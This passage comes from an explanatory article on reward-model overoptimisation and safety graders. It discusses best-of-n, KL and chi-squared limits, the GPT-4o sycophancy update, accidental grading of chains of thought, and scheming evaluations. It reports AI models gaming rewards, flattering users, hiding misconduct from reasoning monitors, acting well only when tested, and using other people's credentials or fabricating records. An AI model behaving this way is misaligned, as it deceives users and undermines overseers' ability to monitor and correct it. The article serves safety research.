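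Heavy tails also affect sampling. Kwa and colleagues consider a search that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value V and have a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V of accepted outputs returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. If instead the errors' tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V rises indefinitely.

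Light tails give no such guarantee when the errors depend on V. In an example from the same work, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. A score of 10 then almost always comes from an output with a V of at most 1 and a large error, since a V of 10 is far less likely. The limit of the average true value is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, optimisation stops helping. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall, if the reward models in that experiment had light-tailed errors.

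### Tails measured in two reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words) with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for the random sequences. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

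Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but its probability under that model was about e^(−1,340), so sampling would never find it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A KL limit would therefore work well against this sequence.

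These results are weak evidence about errors. The experiments measured U, and a light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed W but doesn't prove it. A sample of 16,000 texts would also almost certainly not include a fault that appears once in a billion. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not represent current ones.

A developer can rule out heavy-tailed scores by capping them. But if the true value is heavy-tailed, a cap introduces a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

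### What training would find

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the KL limit, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds. Policy-gradient methods learn only from the outputs they sample, and ten million samples from the reference policy would have a 1% chance of including the one-in-a-billion fault.

Training can still reach a rare fault through more common ones. Suppose the fault is a combination of nine bad habits, such as flattery and invented citations, and the reference policy shows each one independently in a tenth of its outputs. All nine then appear together in one output in a billion. But each habit appears often in the training samples, so if the predictor gives a point for each one, training can reinforce all nine.

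At a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, the ideal policy for that predictor shows each habit in 56% of its outputs and all nine in about 0.6%. Best-of-1,000 has the same KL divergence and a similar average score (4.7 points, against 5.1 for the ideal policy), but it shows all nine habits at most one time in a million. If the predictor gave points only for the complete set, the fault would be just as rare at the start, but training would almost certainly never sample it.

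A KL limit therefore protects better against isolated errors, which training is unlikely to find anyway, than against errors where the score rises step by step from common outputs to rare ones. The preference for ever longer answers, described earlier, is a plausible example of such a gradual error.

### Coverage and chi-squared pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a measure that reacts much more strongly when a policy concentrates on rare outputs. For a policy q and reference policy p, it is

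C(q) = E[q(y)/p(y)], with y drawn from q

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, while C averages the ratio itself. C is about 500 for best-of-1,000 and about 100 million for the policy that produces the fault 31.5% of the time, although both have a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

C limits how wrong the predictor can be on the policy's outputs. If ε² is the predictor's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

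E_q[|W|] ≤ ε · √C(q)

With ε = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.22 for best-of-1,000. For the other policy, the upper bound is 100, which is useless if scores range from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues judge a method by its regret, which is how far its true value falls short of a good target policy's. They write C* for the target's C. A low C* means the reference policy has good coverage, so it already produces the target's outputs fairly often. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about ε√C*/4 on every problem, however much computation it uses.

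For best-of-n, with scores from 0 to R, their upper limit on regret is roughly

R · C*/n + ε√n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term R · C*/n reflects the risk that none of the n draws is good enough, and ε√n reflects the growing error of the selected output. With R = 1, C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 for n = 10, 0.20 for n = 100, 0.33 for n = 1,000 and 1.00 for n = 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also construct problems where regret grows with √n. For any choice of n, there is a problem where best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3) or more, even with good coverage. Making the predictor eight times as accurate reduces that regret only fourfold, whereas the best possible method would reduce it eightfold.

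Best-of-n does better when the largest ratio of an output's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy is not much more than the average ratio C*. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers. If the reference policy is right 5% of the time, a target policy that keeps only the right answers makes each one 20 times as likely, so the average and maximum ratios are both 20. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is then close to optimal.

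The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose penalises the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (C(q) − 1)/2. For a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is

q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's weight rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and R, no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, the method can multiply an output's probability by at most 101, compared with up to e^100 under a KL penalty of the same strength. The one-in-a-billion fault would appear at most about once in ten million outputs.

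The method draws N outputs from the reference policy and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A larger N brings the result closer to the ideal policy but doesn't make the selection stricter, so the guarantee never gets worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it limits how far a high score can raise the probability of a rare output. Unlike the caution method, it doesn't estimate how unfamiliar each output is. With β = ε/√C*, its regret is within a constant factor of the best possible, but a developer usually knows neither ε nor C*.

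Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-8,192 on two sets of mathematics questions and one of mathematics and chemistry, using Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy. Each cell gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the reference policy, first for chi-squared pessimism and then for best-of-n:

| Test | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
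| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The clearest gain was with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n lowered accuracy. The table also gives pessimism an advantage by using the best β for each case while keeping n at 8,192. A smaller n might have removed much of the gap.

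### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favourably than the earlier study, which Block also worked on. They argue that developers usually learn about quality from comparisons, so the average of V is a somewhat artificial measure. They instead use the win rate, the probability that a policy's output beats one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the predictor's error by δ, the share of pairs of reference outputs it ranks wrongly.

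Best-of-n loses at most about nδ in win rate to predictor errors, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. It also loses some win rate if the target policy multiplies some probabilities by much more than n. Sriraman and Block prove that, with the right n, the total loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method can give. They also prove that chi-squared pessimism can do many times worse by this measure.

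The two verdicts differ mainly because of rare outputs. The problems on which best-of-n has high regret involve outputs that the reference policy seldom produces, and that greatly affect the average true value but hardly change the win rate. Suppose a policy's outputs are usually better than the reference policy's, but one in 1,000 has a true value of −10,000. That output lowers the average by 10, but the win rate by at most 0.001. Win rate is therefore a poor measure of rare, serious faults, though it may be a reasonable measure of a chatbot's style.

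Even when measured by win rate, results get worse if n is too large, because the predictor's errors then dominate the selection. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the highest-scoring N/M, where M is fixed. With M = 1,000, this multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1,000, however large N is. With a million draws, the one-in-a-billion fault would therefore occur at most one time in a million, whereas plain best-of-n could produce it one time in 1,000. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and a developer still has to choose M.

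### Choosing how strongly to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the strength of selection at which overoptimisation begins. For best-of-n, the threshold depends only on v(u), the average true value of outputs at score rank u (from 0 to 1). The score rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the average true value of that draw is the integral of v(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1.

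If v(u) = u − u^100, for example, true value rises with rank over about 95% of outputs and then falls to zero at the very top. The average for best-of-n is

99n / ((n + 1)(n + 100))

This is 0.49 for n = 1 and peaks at 0.82 for n = 10, the hacking threshold. It falls to 0.49 by n = 100 and 0.09 by n = 1,000.

The curve can have more than one turning point, although the paper states that it has at most one for any bounded true value. Suppose v is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.30 for n = 1, 0.39 for n = 2, 0.03 for n = 20 and nearly 1 for n = 10,000. A developer who sees the true value start to fall therefore can't be certain that it will keep falling. The paper's claim does hold if v itself rises and then falls.

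HedgeTune, the paper's algorithm for finding the threshold, needs true values for a sample of outputs as well as the predictor's scores, but one round of new ratings may be enough. It can tune either n or soft best-of-n, which selects each of the n draws with probability proportional to e^(λU). In a test where the predictor misranked only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% higher true value than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

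In a more realistic test, the researchers trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true value rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. With some reward models, any selection lowered the true value, so the best setting was no selection.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible at the same average score, so the paper suggests it as a stand-in for KL-penalised reinforcement learning that needs less computation. But this comparison replaces each score with its rank. Best-of-Poisson multiplies any output's probability by at most μ + 1, while KL-penalised training on raw scores has no such limit, as the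 example with nine habits shows. Training on ranks would remove much of the danger from extreme scores.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, vary the type of penalty from prompt to prompt. After rescaling scores to lie between 0 and 1, they give each draw the weight

(1 + (α − 1)U/λ)^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 it is linear, as in chi-squared pessimism. With λ = 0.1, an output that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, but only 1.8 times when α = 2.

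The method chooses α based on how the highest scores for a prompt are spread. α moves towards 2 when many draws score close to the maximum. When high scores are rare, the method selects more aggressively to find the few outstanding answers. Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues use the term differently, and a score that can't exceed 1 has no heavy tail in their sense.

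Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three reference policies and four reward models, using up to 1,024 draws on the same three benchmarks as Huang and colleagues. They report that it reached higher peak accuracy than chi-squared pessimism and avoided the decline of best-of-n. On a separate set of 500 prompts, the estimated tails varied widely between prompts, which supports treating prompts differently. They warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws. A more basic weakness is that the method depends only on scores, so it treats two prompts with similar-looking scores alike even if the predictor is right about the top answers to one and wrong about those to the other.

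### Measuring the errors at extreme scores

Measuring W at extreme scores in current reward models would do most to show how much protection a KL limit gives. Researchers could draw 100,000 outputs per prompt, group them by score rank and have people compare outputs from each group with ordinary ones. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert the preference rates to the predictor's scale. If the predictor scores an output 8 points above ordinary ones but people prefer it only 73% of the time, its true lead is about 1 point and the predictor overrates it by about 7.

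How fast errors grow with rarity would indicate the kind of tail. Under the power law used earlier, one output in 1,000 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. Under an exponential tail, those thresholds are about 7 and 14. The same ratings would give v(u), which researchers could use to predict the true value of best-of-n for every n up to several thousand.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate test because a trained policy may produce outputs that never appear among the reference policy's samples. Researchers could have people identify faults in the trained policy's outputs, then search a million reference outputs for each fault. If a fault appears in 1% of the trained policy's outputs and in none of the million, its probability under the reference policy was very likely below three in a million. Training would then have made the fault at least 3,000 times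 as common, which is more than the 1,000-fold increase that best-of-1,000 can produce at most.

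## Automated safety graders trained on fixed labels

Developers train a safety grader on a fixed set of outputs that people have labelled safe or harmful, so its errors, like a reward model's, can grow when the generator changes. But a grader's task is narrower, which affects how its errors arise and how much harm they do.

### Scores, thresholds and rare failures

A grader's score s is usually an estimated probability that the output is safe, between 0 and 1. This rules out heavy-tailed errors, because the grader can't overrate any output by more than 1. Developers lose this protection if they reward the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. Many classifiers compute the log-odds before converting them to a probability. If one output scores 0.99 and another 0.999999, then with a KL penalty of strength κ = 0.1, rewarding the probability favours the second output by a factor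 of only 1.1, while rewarding the log-odds favours it by a factor of about 10^40.

Limiting the score doesn't limit the harm, because a cruel joke and working instructions for a weapon both get the label "harmful". Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful outputs do one unit of harm each and the remaining one does 10,000 units. A grader that catches the 99 mild outputs but passes the severe one misses 1% of harmful outputs and about 99% of the harm.

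If the pass threshold is 0.95, outputs that score 0.96 and 0.99 are equally acceptable. The developer therefore has no reason to look for the highest score and can return a random passing output, much as Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n picks randomly among the top-scoring draws.

Harmful outputs are usually rare, so random labelling finds few of them. If 1% of outputs are harmful, 10,000 labels include about 100 harmful examples. If the grader misses one of those, its estimated miss rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If a kind of harm appears once in 100,000 outputs, the 10,000 labels have a 90% chance of including no examples of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that some serious failures are too rare to show up in routine use, or too damaging to risk there. Developers can write such examples or provoke a model into producing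 them, but these may differ from the failures a future generator would produce.

### Filtering, training and gradient search

Developers can use a grader to filter a generator's outputs, to train the generator, or to guide a search with the grader's gradient.

Filtering blocks outputs that score below the threshold and leaves the generator unchanged. If a share P of outputs passes, the filter multiplies the probability of each passing output by 1/P. A grader that passes 94% of outputs therefore raises the probability of any output by at most about 6%, and the KL divergence from the unfiltered generator is 0.06 nats. If the labels came from this generator, the passed outputs stay close to the labelled data. Picking the highest-scoring of n outputs, by contrast, could multiply an output's probability by up to n. The limit for filtering also assumes that prompts stay much the same, so it doesn't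 apply if users keep rewriting their prompts to get past the filter, which is itself a form of search.

Training against the grader's score changes the generator itself. Only the KL penalty and the number and size of the updates limit how far its outputs move from the labelled data, but a rare fault can become common even under a tight KL limit.

Gradient search stays near the labelled data only if it starts there and takes few, small steps. Unless the developer adds a penalty, nothing makes it avoid outputs that a generator would hardly ever produce. Adversarial examples show that such searches can find images that classifiers mislabel, and there is no good reason to expect safety classifiers to be different. Developers can also use the search to improve the grader, by having people label what it finds and retraining the grader on those labels.

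### How training can undo a good grader

Let h be the share of outputs that are harmful, m the share of harmful outputs that the grader passes, and c the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The harmful share of the outputs that pass is then

hm / (hm + (1 − h)c)

The figures in this example are illustrative:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all outputs | 1% | 10% |
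| Harmful outputs that pass | 1% | 50% |
| Harmless outputs that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful share of passed outputs | 0.01% | 5.5% |

Training has made harmful outputs about 500 times as common among those that pass. Most of this rise comes from a shift towards the kinds of harm that the grader misses. Harmful outputs have also become more common overall, but if the grader had still caught 99% of them, they would make up only about 0.12% of the outputs that pass.

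The developer would see little sign of this. The grader's accuracy on its test set stays at 95%, because that set contains outputs from the old generator. The overall pass rate falls only from 94% to 90.5%. Accuracy was a poor measure from the start, since a grader that passed everything would have been 99% accurate.

If passing the grader were the only reward, ideal training would do no worse than filtering. It would raise the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so harmful outputs would remain 0.01% of those that pass. But developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers. Suppose harmful outputs that pass the grader score 0.63 points higher on the other rewards than harmless ones. With κ = 0.1, the ideal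 policy multiplies their odds by e^6.3, or about 540, and they make up about 5.5% of passed outputs. A grader can therefore fail because another reward is higher for the harmful outputs it misses, even if the grader scores all passing outputs equally.

Nobody seems to have published how the share of passed outputs that people judge harmful changes as a model is trained against a real safety grader. The case for this danger rests on studies of reward models, in which Gao and colleagues, among others, found that scores rose while true value fell. Proposed remedies such as ensembles and caution could be used with safety graders too, but the experiments described earlier tested them on helpfulness, summary quality and correct answers rather than safety.

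### Two ways to design a rocket

Garrabrant's rocket example, mentioned earlier, compares two procedures:

- Specification only: an AI system optimises rocket designs to meet a written specification. A person then looks through its designs until one seems good enough to approve.
- Specification and approval: the designers first build a very accurate model of a person. The AI system optimises for the specification and the model's approval together, and a person then checks the designs as before.

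Garrabrant worried more about optimising for approval. He wanted to save human approval as a test set that the optimisation had never used. A test is informative only if bad designs are less likely to pass than good ones. Suppose 10% of designs are bad, whether or not the system has selected for approval. If it hasn't, the person might approve 95% of good designs and 1% of bad ones, so only about 0.1% of approved designs are bad. If it has, the person might approve 99% of good designs and 95% of bad ones. About 9.6% of approved designs are then bad, barely less than the 10% before the check.

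The final check still catches designs that exploit a difference between the model and the real person, which Garrabrant considered the more benign failure. It can't catch designs that would also fool the person, and a more accurate model of the person makes those easier to find.

Several respondents favoured using approval in the optimisation, or doubted that optimising for the specification alone was safe. A specification written by hand may be wrong, and an AI system that optimises hard for the wrong specification will rarely produce a rocket that works. When working designs are rare, the person's occasional mistakes matter much more. Suppose the person approves 95% of working designs and 1% of failures. If half the designs work, about 1% of approved designs are failures. If only one design in 10,000 works, 99% of approved designs are failures.

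The designers can notice this problem, however, because the person approves a design after about two attempts on average with the good specification and about 100 with the bad one. One commenter thought it unrealistic that anyone would keep sampling for so long, and expected the user to study the rejected designs, correct the specification and try again. Each correction passes some information about the judge into the optimisation, which makes the final test slightly less independent. But an approval or rejection carries at most one bit, whereas an AI system could query a model of the person millions of times.

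Another reply proposed a compromise in which a learned model of approval screens the designs produced from the specification, and a person sees only those that score above a high threshold. If one design in 100 passes, convincing but bad designs are at most 100 times as common among those the person sees as among all the designs produced. A threshold that only one in a million designs can pass gives much weaker protection.

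Another reason to use both judges is that two imperfect standards may agree mostly on good designs, which works best when their errors are unrelated. Optimising for both at once can favour the rare designs that both judges get wrong. If one judge is kept out of the optimisation, designs are not optimised to exploit its errors.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A 2025 ChatGPT update shows how a final check can lose this independence. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

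A small change in weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower on the main reward and 1 point higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.1. Lambert says the user ratings overpowered the primary rewards, and his intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move.

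The checks before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reaction. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

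The trial was not independent of the model's training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had therefore rewarded the model for pleasing the same kind of judge that later tested it. The expert testers were more independent of the training, and they noticed that something was wrong.

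This case is weaker evidence about errors far from the training data. Many users probably did like the flattering answers, so the ratings may have recorded their approval accurately. But what users approved of differed from what was good for them, and more ratings of the same kind would have confirmed the mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

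OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the new reward may not have been the main cause. In addition, the ratings measured satisfaction rather than safety.

### Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. Laboratories now try to keep graders from scoring this reasoning during training, because the model may learn to leave out evidence of misconduct while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives this as the reason for its policy against grading chains of thought, and refers to earlier experiments in which the effect occurred.

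The policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear decline in people's and monitors' ability to detect misconduct from the reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake. A technical error gave the reward function access to about 8% of the chains of thought in the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

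These incidents suggest that limited exposure doesn't always ruin the evidence. The 8% figure alone is a poor measure of the damage, because the reasoning may not have affected many of the scores. A small share could still matter if the grader consistently penalised suspicious reasoning in those cases.

OpenAI proposed broader rules on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders have no access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that developers tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. These recommendations can conflict, because a grader without the reasoning may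 be unable to tell an innocent mistake from a deliberate exploit, and so may reward some exploits. Giving it the reasoning could make its scores more accurate at first, but would make the reasoning less reliable as a separate check.

### Gains measured after safety training

Safety training can produce real improvements. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that researchers mixed a small share of conversations testing traits such as honesty and concern for well-being into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, which covered problems such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, which is evidence against the model having learnt only to please one grader. However, the number of improved benchmarks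 doesn't measure the frequency of rare, severe failures, and automated judges used for both training and testing could share errors.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training models to reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained.

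The models may also have become better at recognising tests. In the extreme case, o3 could have learnt to recognise 97% of the tests and behave well in those, while keeping its 13% rate everywhere else, and the measured rate would again be about 0.4%. This is an upper limit on the role of test recognition, not an estimate. In a later study that OpenAI describes, models especially prone to "metagaming", which involves reasoning about what a test is meant to check, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

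### Fresh labels during training

A developer can detect the failure in the worked example during training by having people label outputs that pass the grader. On average, they would need to label about 9,400 passed outputs to find one harmful one before training, but only 18 afterwards. Small samples are therefore enough to reveal a large failure, but not to confirm that a very low failure rate has stayed low. If people label 3,000 random passed outputs and find nothing harmful, the developer can be about 95% confident that the harmful share is below 0.1%.

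The developer can also use new labels to repair the grader, but should keep some of them out of its training. A grader retrained on a particular failure will usually catch that example, even if it hasn't learnt to catch similar ones. The developer can use the held-out labels to test whether it has, as long as they don't keep adjusting the grader until it passes. The held-out examples must also come from the current generator, since examples from the old one wouldn't reflect how its outputs have changed.

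The evidence for refreshing labels during training again comes mainly from reward models. Christiano and colleagues' agents learnt less well when people compared their behaviour only at the start of training. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts gains from retraining the reward model in rounds, though they didn't test this prediction. OpenAI has used a related approach for its safety tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored limited access.

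Waiting for rare failures to appear is slow, so OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. The agents change a task, observe the model's response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests. The search adds labels where random sampling would provide few, but its failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the auditors look for failures on purpose.

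Fresh labels can also come too late. A person can safely label a dangerous paragraph from a generator if nobody else has received it, but once an agent has deleted a company's records, a label can only prevent a repeat. A capable agent may also find a harmful plan that scores highly by reasoning, without having tried anything similar during training. For such agents, people need to judge proposed actions before the agent carries them out, or test the agent in an isolated simulation.

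Outside assessors can provide a further check. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards. The assessors can examine training data and saved versions of models, though thezvi argues that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Like any other judge, outside assessors can lose their independence if developers train models to satisfy their tests.
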